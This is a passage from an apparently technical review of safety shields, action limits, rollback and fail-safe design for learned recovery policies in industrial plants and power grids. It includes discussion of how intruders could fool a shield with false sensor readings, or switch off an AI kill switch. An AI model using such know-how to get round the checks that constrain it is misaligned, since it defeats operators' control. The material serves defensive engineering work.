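and accident reports supply only part of the top line. Suppose, with invented figures, that a protection scheme acts 1,000 times in ten years and does serious harm five times. Its failure rate is 0.5 per cent, but someone who reads only the five inquiries will find that it failed every time.

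Some successes of automatic control are on record. In August 2019, two large generating sites in Great Britain lost output after a lightning strike. Automatic load shedding cut off about a million customers, and the frequency returned to normal within minutes. During the Iberian collapse, relays disconnected the lines to France and kept the disturbance from spreading across Europe. Engineers who judged automatic disconnection only by what happened at the Spanish plants would miss this benefit.

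Some claims about what would have prevented an accident are also better supported than others. The Iberian panel tested some of them in simulation and found that larger reserves of reactive power could have stopped the cascade. More inertia, the steadying effect of heavy rotating machines, would not have kept Spain and Portugal synchronized with the rest of the European grid. The remedies for Hatch and Triton are inferred from the sequence of events, without a comparable test.

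Missing evidence limits even a thorough inquiry. The Iberian panel could not establish why most of the plants in the 12:33:17 group disconnected. Jeffries and colleagues found little public information about the refinery's response to Triton and suspect confidentiality agreements are the reason. Companies involved in an incident also have an interest in how others interpret it. ENTSO-E's *28 April 2025 Blackout* (2026) lists experts from the Spanish and Portuguese grid operators among the panel's members, although experts from two unaffected operators led the panel.

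AGL, Red Eléctrica and the owner of Hatch all said that their own equipment had worked as designed. They may all be right, because a grid can collapse even when a turbine operates according to its settings and a load-shedding scheme disconnects exactly the customers it was designed to disconnect. Testing a device against its specification does not reveal a mistake in the specification or a harmful interaction with other devices.

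### What carries over to learned policies

The clearest lesson concerns many devices that respond to the same signal. Let k be the average number of further disconnections that each disconnection causes. In a simple model where k stays constant and below 1, one disconnection leads on average to

1 / (1 − k)

disconnections in total, including itself. That is 2 when k is 0.5 and 10 when k is 0.9. If k is 1 or more, the cascade can continue until little remains connected. Nobody can measure k by testing one device alone, because it depends on how the others respond.

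Learned policies could raise k if many utilities bought the same policy. A reading that misled one copy would probably mislead the others, and they might all disconnect equipment within the same 30 seconds. Tests therefore need to run many copies on one simulated grid, with limits on the copies' combined actions as well as on each copy's actions.

The problems with the South Australian counter and the AWS check could also occur with an AI recovery system. A simulator may omit an important protection setting, such as the counter, and any controller may act on out-of-date information, as happened with the AWS check. Either can happen whether an engineer wrote the rule or a training process produced it.

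A learned policy is harder to repair after an accident than a conventional controller. After the South Australian blackout, engineers could find and change the setting that had caused the trouble, which was the number of voltage dips allowed before disconnection. A learned policy has no single number that controls this behaviour. Retraining it to handle one accident may change its behaviour elsewhere, so engineers would have to repeat earlier tests. An external limit on the policy's actions is still as easy to inspect as a relay setting.

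A learned policy might also avoid some of these mistakes. The Ohio relay measured only the voltage and current on its own line, whereas a policy with measurements from the whole region could learn to distinguish heavy load from a short circuit. It would need reliable communications and training that included such cases. The accidents are a reason to test policies for this ability, but they are not evidence that existing policies have it.

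In all of these cases except Triton, nobody was trying to cause the failure. An attacker who knew the voltage at which nearby plants disconnect could try to raise the voltage to that level, and one who knew that missing data triggers a shutdown could delete the data. Engineers can therefore learn little from accident records about how often an automatic response would do harm when someone is trying to provoke it.

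## Action limits and independent safety shields

Engineers cannot list in advance every situation in which a learned policy will act, but they can decide in advance what it may do. An action limit is a fixed bound on which equipment the policy may touch, how large a change it may make, how often, for how long, and in how many places at once. For the plant with two water tanks, the limits might be:

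| Dimension | Example |
|---|---|
| Equipment | The policy may reset the two PLCs and the operators' machines, but never a safety controller |
| Size | It may lower a tank's target level by at most 10 per cent |
| Rate | It may reset the same PLC once an hour |
| Duration | An isolated network segment reconnects after 30 minutes unless someone extends the isolation |
| Simultaneous actions | Only one PLC may restart at a time |

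Leaving out one dimension can make the others useless. If a grid policy lets each action cut off 5 per cent of the remaining load but sets no rate limit, ten consecutive actions can cut off about 40 per cent. Duration limits carry their own risk because ending an action also changes the plant. If an isolated system reconnects automatically after 30 minutes while the intruder is still active, the attack can spread.

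*Adaptive Dynamic Security for Operational Technology Against AI-Powered Attacks* (Ghanem, 2026) proposes a catalogue that defines every permitted action before the system goes live. Each entry lists the equipment affected, expected benefit, side effects, required approval, maximum duration, how to undo the action and what to log. "Increase passive logging on the Cell 2 gateway for 30 minutes" is specific enough for the catalogue, but "Block suspicious traffic" is too vague because it omits the machines, protocol and duration.

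### Three ways to impose a limit

The simplest way to impose a limit is to subtract a penalty from the reward whenever the policy breaks it, but this only discourages breaches. If a breach earns more reward than the penalty removes, training reinforces it. The policy may also break the limit in situations that training never covered. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports a test in which a program had to avoid lava in a simple simulated world. The program learned to earn a reasonable reward but kept breaking the safety rule throughout training.

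A constrained decision process keeps safety separate from the reward. Each action has a safety cost c, and training looks for the highest reward among policies that satisfy

E[c₀ + γ · c₁ + γ² · c₂ + …] ≤ ξ.

E is the average over all possible outcomes, γ is the discount factor and ξ is the limit. Because the limit applies to an average, a single action can far exceed it. Suppose the limit is 10 litres spilled per attack, without discounting. A policy that spills nothing in 99 attacks and 1,000 litres in the hundredth meets the limit exactly.

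Jin (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning Meets the Power Grid*, distinguishes four kinds of safety constraint:

| What the constraint limits | How firmly | Examples of use |
|---|---|---|
| Total cost over time | On average | Battery wear, heating of lines |
| Cost at each step | On average | Voltage, vehicle charging rates |
| Total cost over time | With certainty | Stability of the grid |
| Cost at each step | With certainty | Frequency, restoring critical customers |

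Restoration is in the strictest group because one wrong step can cause further damage. Engineers can make it nearly certain that harm stays below a given level by limiting the average harm, but the average must be far below that level. The chance that harm exceeds the level is at most the average divided by the level. To guarantee in this way that no more than one attack in 1,000 spills over 10 litres, engineers would have to keep the average spill per attack to 0.01 litres. Jin warns that strict constraints can make a policy too cautious or leave no workable policy.

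A safety shield checks each action just before it happens. In Ghanem's version,

executed action = π(b) if Σ(π(b), b) = 1, and a_safe otherwise.

Here b is the belief about the plant's state, π(b) is the action the policy proposes, and Σ is the shield's check, which equals 1 if the action passes. The fallback a_safe is an action engineers chose beforehand, such as leaving all settings unchanged. Forbidden actions never reach the plant, so the policy gains nothing by proposing them. Safety then depends on the check and the fallback rather than on how well the policy was trained.

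Engineers can combine all three methods. Kim and Linnert, in *Safe Reinforcement Learning for 110kV Distribution Grid Restoration*, outline a student project that would penalise violations, limit their average number and add a shield. The policy would choose only from a list of restoration steps drawn up by experts. The outline gives no results.

### From flight control to learned policies

Shields are older than learned recovery policies. In 2001 the computer scientist Lui Sha published an article on the Simplex architecture, which pairs a controller too complex to verify fully with a simple one that engineers can verify. In *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns*, Sha (2008) explains the principle with two sorting programs, one slow and proven correct, the other fast and unproven. The computer runs the fast one and checks that the list is in order.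 If the check fails or time runs out, it uses the slow one.

A list is easy to check, but nobody may be able to tell beforehand whether a control command is correct. Simplex therefore checks only whether the plant would remain stable after the command, and rejects only commands that might lead to instability. Sha's practical example is the Boeing 777, which has a sophisticated new controller and another based on the older 747's control laws. The new controller should keep the aircraft within the range that the old one can handle.

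Aircraft also have standard escape manoeuvres. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) describes a system that prevents ground collisions by taking over from the normal controller and performing a preset roll and pull. A plant under attack may have no fallback as dependable. Its ordinary PLC program is simple and well tested, but the intruder may have changed it.

Sha requires that faults in the complex software cannot corrupt the simple part, that the simple part runs in time, and that it still works under every fault the designers assumed. A cyberattack threatens the first condition most directly. *S3A* (2012) puts the safety controller and the switching logic on separate hardware, because attackers can reprogram even a trusted controller, as the Stuxnet malware did with PLCs. An intruder who compromised the engineering workstation would also compromise a shield running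 on it.

Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues applied the idea to reinforcement learning in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2017). Their method computes the shield before training from a written safety rule and a simplified model of how the environment can behave. It finds every state from which the rule can still be kept, even if the environment behaves as badly as the model allows. The shield then permits only actions that keep the system within those states. It can either give the policy a list of safe actions to choose from or replace an unsafe action after the policy has chosen it.

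Their example of a hot-water tank shows why a shield has to look ahead. The tank holds 100 litres and must neither overflow nor run dry. An open inlet valve lets in 1 to 2 litres a second, and users draw 0 to 1 litre a second. To reduce wear, the valve must keep each setting for at least three seconds. In that time up to 6 litres can flow in, so the shield forbids opening the valve above 93 litres:

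93 + 3 × 2 = 99.

When the tank is nearly empty, the shield keeps the valve open until the level reaches 4 litres, because users could draw 3 litres during three seconds with the valve closed. A rule based only on the current level might let the valve open at 98 litres. The tank could then be full one second later, but the valve would have to stay open for another two seconds.

The guarantee holds only if the model is right. If a faulty pressure regulator let in 3 litres a second, opening the valve at 93 litres could add 9 litres and flood the room. Alshiekh and colleagues consider some model unavoidable, because without one no one can tell which actions are unsafe. They also point out that the shield has to stay on after training, since the finished policy may still propose unsafe actions.

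### A shielded policy in a simulated factory

Ghanem, at Keele University in Britain, combined the catalogue and the shield in a system called ADS-OT. Its learned policy adjusts a plant's defences, for example by recording more traffic, requiring stronger authentication, planting decoy files or checking commands to PLCs more strictly. It does not reset controllers. The shield enforces five hard constraints:

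- no active scanning of fragile PLCs
- no unauthorised change to a safety instrumented system
- no change to network segments during an emergency, unless someone has approved it in advance
- no restriction on commands to controllers during a safety-critical recovery
- no action that delays control traffic beyond a set threshold

The simulated factory had 74 devices, including 12 PLCs. The attacker used AI to write a convincing maintenance message, stole an engineer's password, opened a remote session and tried to change a PLC's program. Ghanem compared four defences over 1,000 simulated episodes:

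| Defence | Attacks completed | Average time to detect | Average time to contain | False positives per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Existing fixed controls | 24.7% | 196 min | 310 min | 9 |
| Fixed controls with more monitoring | 13.1% | 134 min | 220 min | 13 |
| Threshold rules | 7.1% | 86 min | 145 min | 22 |
| ADS-OT | 3.3% | 51 min | 90 min | 11 |

Compared with the threshold rules, ADS-OT halved both completed attacks and false positives. It also scored 36 out of 100, against 44, on an index of operating burden that combines analysts' workload, storage, computing and delay. The threshold rules reacted to individual signals, whereas ADS-OT combined weak signals, such as an odd login followed by unexpected use of engineering software, into a single belief. The gain may therefore come from combining signals rather than from reinforcement learning. Ghanem did not test a threshold rule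 on the same belief, which would have separated the two effects.

The trial does not measure what the shield prevents, because all four defences obeyed the same safety constraints. Measuring this would require another run with the shield off and a count of the forbidden actions. The results also do not show how often the shield intervened. Ghanem assumed that data from the gateway and the workstation were reliable.

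The containment times give little support for removing human approval. Even ADS-OT took 90 minutes on average to contain an attack, so a five-minute wait for approval would have added about 6 per cent to that time. Ghanem wants to keep human approval for high-impact actions, except those approved in advance for a specific emergency.

### Two studies on model power grids

*Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with Runtime Safety Shielding for Power Grid Operation* (Malik, 2026) compared grid policies with and without a shield. The policies could disconnect one line at a time or do nothing. Before each action, the shield simulated the grid one step ahead. If any line would exceed its limit, the shield vetoed the action and the grid continued unchanged.

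In the stress test, a small grid lost a line at the start and the policy had to keep it running for up to 200 steps. One policy chose line actions directly, and a two-level policy first chose a goal for the layout of the grid. These are averages over 20 episodes:

| Policy | Steps survived | Peak line load, as a share of the limit | Vetoes per episode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct, no shield | 50 | 121% | 0 |
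| Direct, with shield | 158 | 114% | 23.6 |
| Two-level, with shield | 200 | 85% | 0.25 |

The shield tripled the direct policy's survival time but did not keep the lines within their limits, which Malik describes as hard constraints. This is probably because the shield's fallback after vetoing an action is to do nothing, so a line that the outage has already overloaded stays overloaded. A shield can block actions that would make matters worse, but it can correct an existing problem only if the policy or the fallback includes an action that does so.

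The two-level policy needed only one veto in every four episodes. Malik gives no result for it without the shield in this test, so it is unclear how much the shield contributed to its success. On a larger, 118-bus grid, all policies lasted the full 200 steps, including those without a shield. The direct policy without a shield peaked at 88 per cent of the line limit, and the best shielded policy peaked at 87 per cent.

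The shield also had a complete view of the grid and a simulator that matched it, and an attack could take away both. These policies could not reconnect lines, which restoring a grid requires. The paper is unfinished and still contains a note to insert the charts. It also gives two different accounts of what replaces a vetoed action.

Maiti and Dey (2024), in *Smart Grid Security*, checked a learned policy before use instead of checking each action during use. The policy triggers existing protections, such as load shedding and generator trips, and sets their timing and amount. In one simulated attack on a 39-bus grid, the frequency left its safe range after one second. Conventional protection disconnected all generation at 2.5 seconds, too late to prevent damage to customers' equipment. The learned policy disconnected 15 per cent at 1.1 seconds, and the frequency returned to the safe range.

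The verification starts with a range of possible measurements, including frequencies up to 80 Hz. It calculates, layer by layer, every output the neural network could produce from them, then checks whether any fall within a set of unsafe conditions. This covers infinitely many inputs, which individual tests cannot do, and it took 20 minutes.

Maiti and Dey first counted any frequency outside 59.5 to 60.5 Hz as unsafe, and the check found counterexamples. They then widened the permitted range to 58 to 62 Hz, outside which the frequency damages customers' equipment, and the check found none. The verified claim is therefore weaker than the goal they trained the policy to meet.

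The calculation also uses the neural network but not a model of the grid. The network outputs breaker commands and generator settings, but the unsafe set consists of frequencies. To prove that the grid stays within 58 to 62 Hz, Maiti and Dey would also need to calculate how the frequency responds to those commands. Their evidence on that point comes from simulated attacks on grids of 14, 37 and 39 buses. They trained the policy on one type of attack at a time and acknowledge that it may do worse against several at once.

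Engineers would have to repeat this check after every retraining, but a shield can stay the same until the plant or the permitted actions change.

### A shield with false readings

If an intruder can use false readings to make the policy choose an unsafe action, the same readings may make the shield allow it. Suppose the hot-water tank contains 95 litres but the intruder makes its sensor report 60. The shield lets the valve open, and the tank overflows. *Runtime Assurance Under Measurement Attack* (Al-Eryani, 2026) shows for mobile networks that a safety monitor's guarantee fails abruptly when an attacker controls too many measurements, and that a few sensors the attacker can't reach can restore much of it.

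A shield can also be designed to work when some sensor readings may be false. Tan, Ong and colleagues (2024), in *Safety of Linear Systems under Severe Sensor Attacks*, calculate every state the plant could be in if some sensors are false, and use that set to design a filter that keeps the plant safe. If one sensor in the tank reads 60 litres and another reads 95, keeping the valve closed is safe whichever is right. If they read 2 and 95, no action is safe in both cases, because opening the valve could flood the room and closing it could empty the tank. The plant then needs a third source of information, such as a float switch with its own wiring or a person who looks at the tank.

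A shield can limit which equipment the AI operates, how often it acts, how long each action lasts and how many actions run at once. To enforce these limits, it needs no plant measurements, only a clock and a record of the actions it has allowed. False readings might still cause one needless reset, but the shield would block a rapid series of them. These limits are therefore the hardest for an intruder to defeat, as long as the intruder cannot reach the shield.

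### Permitted actions that do harm together

Suppose three parallel power lines each carry 60 megawatts and can carry up to 100. If one disconnects, the other two carry 90 each, which is safe. Suppose two policies at different substations each propose to disconnect a different line at the same moment. Each shield simulates only its own policy's action, predicts 90 megawatts on the remaining lines and approves. Both lines disconnect, and the third has to carry 180 megawatts, which is 80 over its limit.

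*A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* (2025) describes both separate shields for each program and a central shield that monitors their joint actions. A central shield would catch this case, but it depends on communications that an attacker may cut. A simpler safeguard is to let only one substation at a time disconnect a line while the others wait their turn. With either safeguard, the substations need a rule for what to do when they lose contact.

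Risks can also add up over time. If the acceptable risk of an overflow is 10 per cent, an action with a 6 per cent risk passes the check. But two such actions together carry a risk of about 12 per cent, and ten carry about 46 per cent. *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (Heck, Macák and colleagues, 2026) shows that a common type of shield can let the total risk exceed the limit in this way, because it judges each action without regard to earlier ones.

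Keeping a running total helps, but Heck and colleagues prove that no shield of this kind can both keep the overall risk within a chosen limit and leave every safe policy alone. Suppose one of two equally likely faults will occur, and the acceptable risk of disaster is 50 per cent. A policy that responds disastrously to the first fault but correctly to the second is just within the limit, while one that responds disastrously to both exceeds it. If the first fault occurs, both policies take the same action, so the shield cannot distinguish between them. It has to either interfere with the acceptable policy or let the unacceptable one through.

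During recovery, blocking too many actions is safer than blocking too few. But Heck and colleagues note that a shield that blocks every action with any chance of leading to disaster may block most actions. They also built shields that start strict and permit more as they process more sequences of actions, while staying within the risk limit. These shields may need a very large number of sequences, and their guarantee still depends on knowing the probabilities, but nobody knows the probability of an intruder's next move that precisely.

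### A limit that blocks the rescue

The rule that protects the hot-water valve from wear can cause the tank to overflow. Suppose an intruder opens the valve when the tank holds 97 litres. The policy would close it immediately, but the rule keeps it open for three seconds, during which up to 6 litres can flow in. The shield's plan does not cover this situation because the shield would never have opened the valve at that level. Engineers therefore need to rank the limits so that preventing overflow takes priority over preventing wear.

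Ghanem's ban on changing network segments in an emergency raises a similar problem. It prevents the policy from cutting a connection that operators urgently need, but also from cutting off an intruder. His exception for changes approved in advance helps only if someone has foreseen which change will be needed. The advance approval that CISA recommends for containment has the same limitation.

Limits on the size of an action are the hardest to set. In Maiti and Dey's simulations on the 14-bus grid, 5 per cent load shedding and a 10 per cent generator trip were enough to counter one attack. Against another, the policy ordered 30 per cent load shedding at 0.3 seconds and again at 0.6 seconds. This kept the frequency within its safe range, but a 10 per cent cap would have blocked it. No operator could have approved an exception in that time, so engineers would have to set the cap beforehand by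 weighing the harm of a needless 30 per cent cut against the harm of an attack that a smaller cut cannot stop.

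## Rollback and fail-safe states

Some wrong actions will fall within the action limits, so engineers also need a way to undo them. Rollback means returning a system to an earlier known good state after an action. If rollback always worked, a utility could let a learned policy act sooner, because it would lose a few minutes to an unwarranted reset instead of a day. How well rollback works depends on what the action changed.

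Settings such as firewall rules, network addresses and a tank's target level are the easiest to restore, because software can put the stored old values back in seconds. Restoring a PLC's logic is harder, because someone has to reload the program, which often means stopping the PLC while the process keeps running. A physical change can't be undone from a stored copy, so engineers can only compensate for it with another physical change.

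Suppose a faulty command makes a dosing pump raise the chlorine in 100 cubic metres of water from 2 milligrams per litre to 8. Restoring the pump's old setting stops the overdose but leaves the excess chlorine in the water. To dilute it back to 2 milligrams per litre, the plant needs 300 cubic metres of unchlorinated water and a tank that holds 400. If the tank holds only 150, staff have to drain most of the contaminated water and lose it from the supply.

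| Action | What a reversal brings back | What it leaves behind |
|---|---|---|
| Changing a firewall rule | The old rule | Messages lost in the meantime |
| Reloading a PLC's program | The old program | Lost traces of how the intruder got in |
| Stopping a pump | The flow | A shortage further down the line |
| Opening a power line | The connection, if both ends are still in step | The outage |
| Dosing a chemical | Nothing | The chemical, until staff dilute or drain the water |

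Whether an action is reversible also depends on timing. Opening an inlet valve on a half-full tank is reversible until the tank overflows, so a permanent label of "reversible" would sometimes be wrong. A water utility could instead give the label a deadline, calculated from the tank's level and inflow.

### Sorting actions by whether they can be undone

*SENTINEL-RL* (Vallabhaneni, Cagwin and Wild, 2026) describes a defence for office networks that separates reversible countermeasures from irreversible ones. When it runs autonomously, the system may carry out only reversible actions, such as quarantining an email or ending a login session. Wiping data or destroying a credential requires a person's approval. For every action it proposes, the system must also write a rollback script that staff can run with one click. Before acting, it tests the action on a software copy of the network to catch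 mistakes such as isolating the only DNS server.

The division between reversible and irreversible actions is not entirely clear. The paper lists disconnecting a machine as irreversible, although one command would reconnect it. That may be the better label, because work lost during the disconnection cannot be recovered. By the same reasoning, ending a login session is not fully reversible, since the user may lose unsaved work. The paper is also inconsistent about human approval. In one place, reversible containment runs automatically after a second program has checked the evidence, but in another, a person must click to approve any change to the infrastructure.

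Vallabhaneni and colleagues measured how fast the system loaded data and raised alerts, how accurately it recognised attacks, and how soon a recommendation reached the analyst, but they report no test of the rollback scripts. In their experiments, the learned policy chose among four kinds of enquiry and a final verdict, so the results do not show how well it would choose a containment action.

In a plant, a rollback script sends commands to physical equipment. Like any other commands, these can exceed an action limit or arrive at a bad time, so they should pass through the same safety shield.

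### Designing a rollback

A rollback requires a saved copy of the system. CISA and its partners advise owners to establish a known good state, or thresholds for safe behaviour, so they can tell when to restore from a backup. For the water testbed, the copy would include the PLCs' programs, settings and firmware, and the configuration of the network between them. At least one copy should be offline, where an intruder cannot alter it. Because an untested copy may fail in an emergency, staff can verify it beforehand by loading it onto a spare controller and feeding the controller simulated readings.

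The newest backup is not always the safest, because an intruder may already have been inside when the utility made it. *State of ICS/OT Security 2025* (Christopher, 2025) reports a SANS survey of 330 professionals. In about 17 per cent of the incidents they described, detection took more than a month after the break-in, so a plant that kept backups for only 30 days would have had none from before it. In another 13 per cent, the respondents did not know how long detection took. These percentages are approximate because they rest on roughly 70 incidents. A backup made after a break-in may also still be clean, since intruders do not necessarily change any programs.

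An older copy lacks every legitimate change made since it was saved. Engineers can compare the old program with the current one line by line and look for a work order that explains each difference. This takes time, so it is best done before an emergency, each time someone makes a new copy.

The reversal must also be ready before the action starts and must not depend on anything the action disables. If a policy isolates a network segment by cutting a link, and the command to reconnect it has to travel over that link, nobody can undo the isolation remotely. Some network equipment avoids this with a timer that restores the old configuration unless someone confirms the new one within a set number of minutes. The timer runs inside the equipment, so it works even when the link is down. But like any automatic reconnection, it could let an intruder back in.

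Next, engineers have to decide what will trigger the rollback. Suppose, with invented figures, that a policy restarts the PLC that controls an open inlet valve. A normal restart takes 90 seconds, and the tank would overflow after 40 minutes. Reloading the old program takes 5 minutes, and if that fails, a technician needs 25 minutes to reach the valve. The rollback must therefore begin within

40 − 5 − 25 = 10 minutes.

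A trigger set below 90 seconds would interrupt healthy restarts, so three minutes is reasonable. If the tank were fuller and would overflow after 30 minutes, there would be no time to recover from a failed restart. The policy should then prohibit restarting the PLC until a technician is at the valve.

The rollback trigger needs a measurement that stays available during the action. If the PLC being restarted also reports the tank's level, that reading is lost during the restart, when the trigger needs it most. A float switch with its own wiring would still work. After one rollback, the software should also stop the policy from repeating the same action on that equipment, or the action and the rollback could alternate for hours.

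A completed rollback still needs checking. Reading the program back from the PLC and comparing it with the trusted copy shows only whether the right program loaded, not whether the plant works. In the water testbed, an operator would have to watch the tank fill to "high" and drain to "low" at least once, because a mistake in the restored logic might appear only when the valve is due to close.

The restored copy may also contain the weakness that the attacker used. Many of the devices attacked in the July 2026 campaign against US water systems were on the open internet and had default passwords or none. Restoring such a controller from a copy made the day before the attack would bring back the same password settings. The utility should take the controller off the internet, restore the program, set new passwords and only then reconnect it to the rest of the plant.

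### Recovery while the attacker is still present

Oliveira, Tavakkoli Anbarani and colleagues (2025) formally define this precaution in *Robust Recovery and Control of Cyber-physical Discrete Event Systems under Actuator Attacks*. They model a plant as a set of states and the events that move it from one state to another. A control program forbids certain events in certain states, but the attacker can make some of them happen anyway.

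A state is *unsafe* if it involves damage. It is *vulnerable* if an event that the attacker can trigger is possible there, even if that event would do no immediate harm. The *robust region* is a set of states that are neither unsafe nor vulnerable. After an attack, a path counts as a robust recovery if it meets four conditions:

- It ends in the robust region.
- It passes through no unsafe or vulnerable state.
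- No series of events outside the controller's influence can lead from any point on the path to an unsafe or vulnerable state.
- If such an event pushes the plant off the path, another path from there meets the same conditions.

These conditions are demanding even in a simple case. Suppose an intruder has just opened a tank's inlet valve remotely. Closing the valve would leave the plant vulnerable because the intruder could open it again, so this reversal fails the second condition. A robust recovery would leave the valve open at first, shut off the supply at a hand-operated valve upstream, disconnect the inlet valve's remote control, and then close the inlet valve by hand. This recovery would still fail the third condition if the tank could overflow before anyone reached the upstream valve, a problem that an overflow pipe would solve.

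Oliveira and colleagues compare their definition with earlier methods. One resets the plant to its initial state, where the attacker can strike again in the same way. Another assumes that defenders cut the attacker off as soon as they detect the attack. A third switches to a backup controller that attackers supposedly cannot compromise. The new definition needs none of these assumptions, but it requires that the controller notice the attack as soon as the forbidden event occurs, that engineers know which equipment the attacker can command, and that someone has already worked out the robust region. That region shrinks as the attacker gains command of more equipment, and in a badly exposed plant it may be too small for the plant to provide any useful service.

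Engineers can use the definition to test a learned recovery policy, at least on a model of the plant, by listing the states its recovery sequence passes through and looking for any in which the intruder could act again. Le and Stadler's cost table, by contrast, has no penalty for returning a machine to service with the same weakness.

### When closing a line does not undo opening it

Power lines are a hard case for rollback, even though one command opens a line's breaker and the opposite command closes it. Grids routinely reclose lines automatically, often within about a second of a lightning strike. This usually works because other lines still connect the two ends and keep them synchronized.

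An attacker who opens every line between two regions removes that link. The region that was exporting power now has a surplus, so its frequency rises, while the other region's frequency falls. The alternating voltages at the two ends of the open line drift apart. If both have the same size V and differ in phase by an angle δ, the voltage across the open breaker is

2 · V · sin(δ / 2).

The voltage across an open breaker is almost zero when the two sides are in phase. It equals the normal voltage V when they are 60 degrees apart and twice that at 180 degrees. Closing the breaker at a large angle drives a surge of current through the line and jolts the generators on both sides, which can damage them or trip the protective relays again.

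The phase angle between the two regions changes by 360 degrees a second for each hertz of difference in their frequencies. At a difference of 0.1 Hz, the regions align every 10 seconds and stay within 10 degrees of alignment for about 0.56 seconds each time. At 0.5 Hz, they align every 2 seconds and stay within that range for about 0.11 seconds, so a breaker that takes 0.1 seconds to close would need the command 18 degrees before alignment. Even if the breaker closes exactly at alignment, the regions are still running at different frequencies, and power swings back and forth along the line while they settle to a common one.

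Waiting for the two regions' frequencies to converge reduces the shock of reconnecting them but prolongs the separation, and the importing region may have to cut off customers in the meantime. The best time to reconnect depends on the size of the shock, the harm from longer separation, and how the two regions respond after the attack.

In *Cyber-Attack Recovery Strategy for Smart Grid Based on Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Wei, Wan and He (2020) trained a policy to choose when to reclose transmission lines after a cyber-attack. In their scenario, an attacker takes control of substations and trips all the transmission lines between regions. They generated training data by simulating the grid's behaviour during the attack and the recovery. They report that the policy minimised the attack's impact in various simulated scenarios.

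A conventional synchronism-check relay already handles part of this task by blocking a breaker from closing unless the differences in voltage, frequency and angle between its two sides are within set limits. A learned policy would have to improve on the relay, for example by choosing among several permissible moments to close the breaker or by coping better with uncertainty about the attack. The policy can also propose a moment and let the relay block the closing if the differences exceed the limits. The relay then acts as a safety shield, provided the attacker cannot change its settings.

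An attacker who still controls the substation can open the line again, and each reclosing would strain the generators again. Defenders therefore need to regain control of the breakers before they close any of them, and the policy's timing matters only after they have done so.

Later studies mostly address related problems. *Reinforcement Learning Based Recloser Control* concerns distribution cables, where reclosing can cause brief overvoltages that damage worn insulation. The method removes infeasible actions before the policy selects one, and the researchers tested it in simulation. *Surrogate Gradient-based Deep Reinforcement Learning for Power System Post-contingency Safety Control* describes a policy that keeps a 39-bus model grid stable during repairs after a cyberattack. In *Adaptive Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, Selim, Zhao and colleagues adjust small local power sources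 to restore normal voltages on attacked feeders while shedding as little load as possible. Mazaheri Khamaneh and colleagues cite the reclosing study, but their battery policy does not reconnect anything.

There seems to be no published trial in which a learned policy reclosed a line between two separated regions of a working grid. Such a trial would be hard to justify because it would mean separating the regions on purpose. A utility could instead let a policy recommend when to close the line during planned reconnections, then compare that recommendation with when the operators and the relay closed it.

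### What a system should do when its controller fails

Rollback requires a working controller or a person to carry it out. A fail-safe state is the condition a system defaults to when its controller fails or gets no answer. Engineers often build it into the hardware. When power is lost, a spring can close a fuel valve or open a cooling valve, so two valves of the same type can have different safe positions.

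Stopping a robot arm or a metal press is usually safe, because the danger comes from movement and nobody outside the factory depends on the next few minutes of production. But stopping a power grid causes the blackout that operators are trying to prevent. Stopping a water supply keeps the tank from overflowing but leaves the town with only the water in storage. A cooling loop has to keep running after the machine it cools has stopped. A nuclear reactor, for instance, still produces about 6 per cent of its full-power heat just after shutdown.

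The alternatives to stopping have weaknesses of their own:

| Default | When it is suitable | When it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Shut down | Stopping removes the danger | Customers or other equipment need the output |
| Hold the last setting | Conditions are steady and the failure is short | Demand changes, or the attacker chose the setting |
| Return to conventional automation | The PLC's program and sensors are sound | The intruder has altered them |
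| Return to manual control | Staff can reach and operate the equipment | The process is too fast or there are too many sites |

Holding the last setting is safe for a limited time that engineers can calculate. Suppose a pump supplies 50 cubic metres an hour, which exactly matches demand at night. If the controller fails overnight and the pump holds its setting, storage starts falling by 30 cubic metres an hour when demand rises to 80 in the morning. A reserve of 120 cubic metres then lasts four hours.

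A learned recovery policy has an advantage over a controller when it fails, because the plant does not need the policy for ordinary operation. If Le and Stadler's policy stopped working, the PLCs would go on filling and draining the tanks. The danger is that the policy may leave an action unfinished. If it isolates a segment and then crashes, the segment stays isolated. A separate program therefore needs a record of unfinished actions and, for each one, an instruction to complete it, reverse it or leave it for a person.

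Engineers should also decide in advance when to stop trusting a policy that still works. CISA and its partners recommend setting thresholds for returning to non-AI systems, for example when the AI's outputs fall below set standards of performance or safety. They also want incident plans to cover how staff can bypass or replace the AI. The SENTINEL-RL design includes a switch that returns the whole system to simple rule-based logging in under a minute. A plant could add a similar switch for its recovery policy, but it must be out of an intruder's reach, or the intruder could use it to turn off the defence.

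The best fallback is usually conventional automation, but if the attacker may have changed the PLCs' programs, only manual control is left.

### How long people can run a plant by hand

Ukrainian electricity distributors restored power manually after the cyberattack of 23 December 2015. Attackers had taken over operators' computers at three regional distributors and opened breakers remotely, cutting off about 225,000 customers. They also overwrote the firmware of devices that passed commands to the substations, so operators could not reclose the breakers from the control room. Staff drove to the substations and closed the breakers by hand, restoring power within about six hours. The distributors were still working under constraints two months later because closing the breakers by hand had not repaired the remote controls.

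This was possible because the breakers had hand controls and the staff knew how to use them. The affected networks also delivered power to customers rather than connecting two regions with their own generators, so staff could close a breaker without synchronizing the two sides. A utility that can operate its equipment only through a screen could not have responded as the Ukrainian utilities did.

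How long other organisations could manage is uncertain. The figure of 15 per cent that the OT Cyber Coalition quotes comes from a SANS survey published on 10 November 2026. Zorz (2026), in *CISOs say OT will survive a cyberattack*, reports that SANS surveyed 696 practitioners about whether their critical processes could sustain safe production in manual mode for more than 48 hours. The answers were:

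| Answer | Share |
|---|---|
| Fully capable | 15% |
| Partially capable | 34% |
| Did not know | 40% |

The survey does not show that 85 per cent of plants would have to stop after two days, because the largest group of respondents did not know whether theirs would. Jason Christopher, the survey's author, wrote that an untested assumption is not a capability. These plants could find out by running a drill.

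Senior security executives gave more optimistic answers in a separate survey. All of them expected production to continue if attackers fully compromised the office network, 38 per cent indefinitely on isolated control systems and 62 per cent for a time on manual controls. Hinton (2026) points out in *Could The Plant Run By Hand After A Cyberattack?* that the two surveys asked different questions and that SANS does not give the number of executives. Several of the survey's seven sponsors sell tools for monitoring industrial networks. Even so, the people who would have to run the plant by hand are probably better judges of manual operation than those who would not. The executives reported that 58 per cent of their incident drills required plant managers and frontline operators to attend, while 83 per cent required office IT security.

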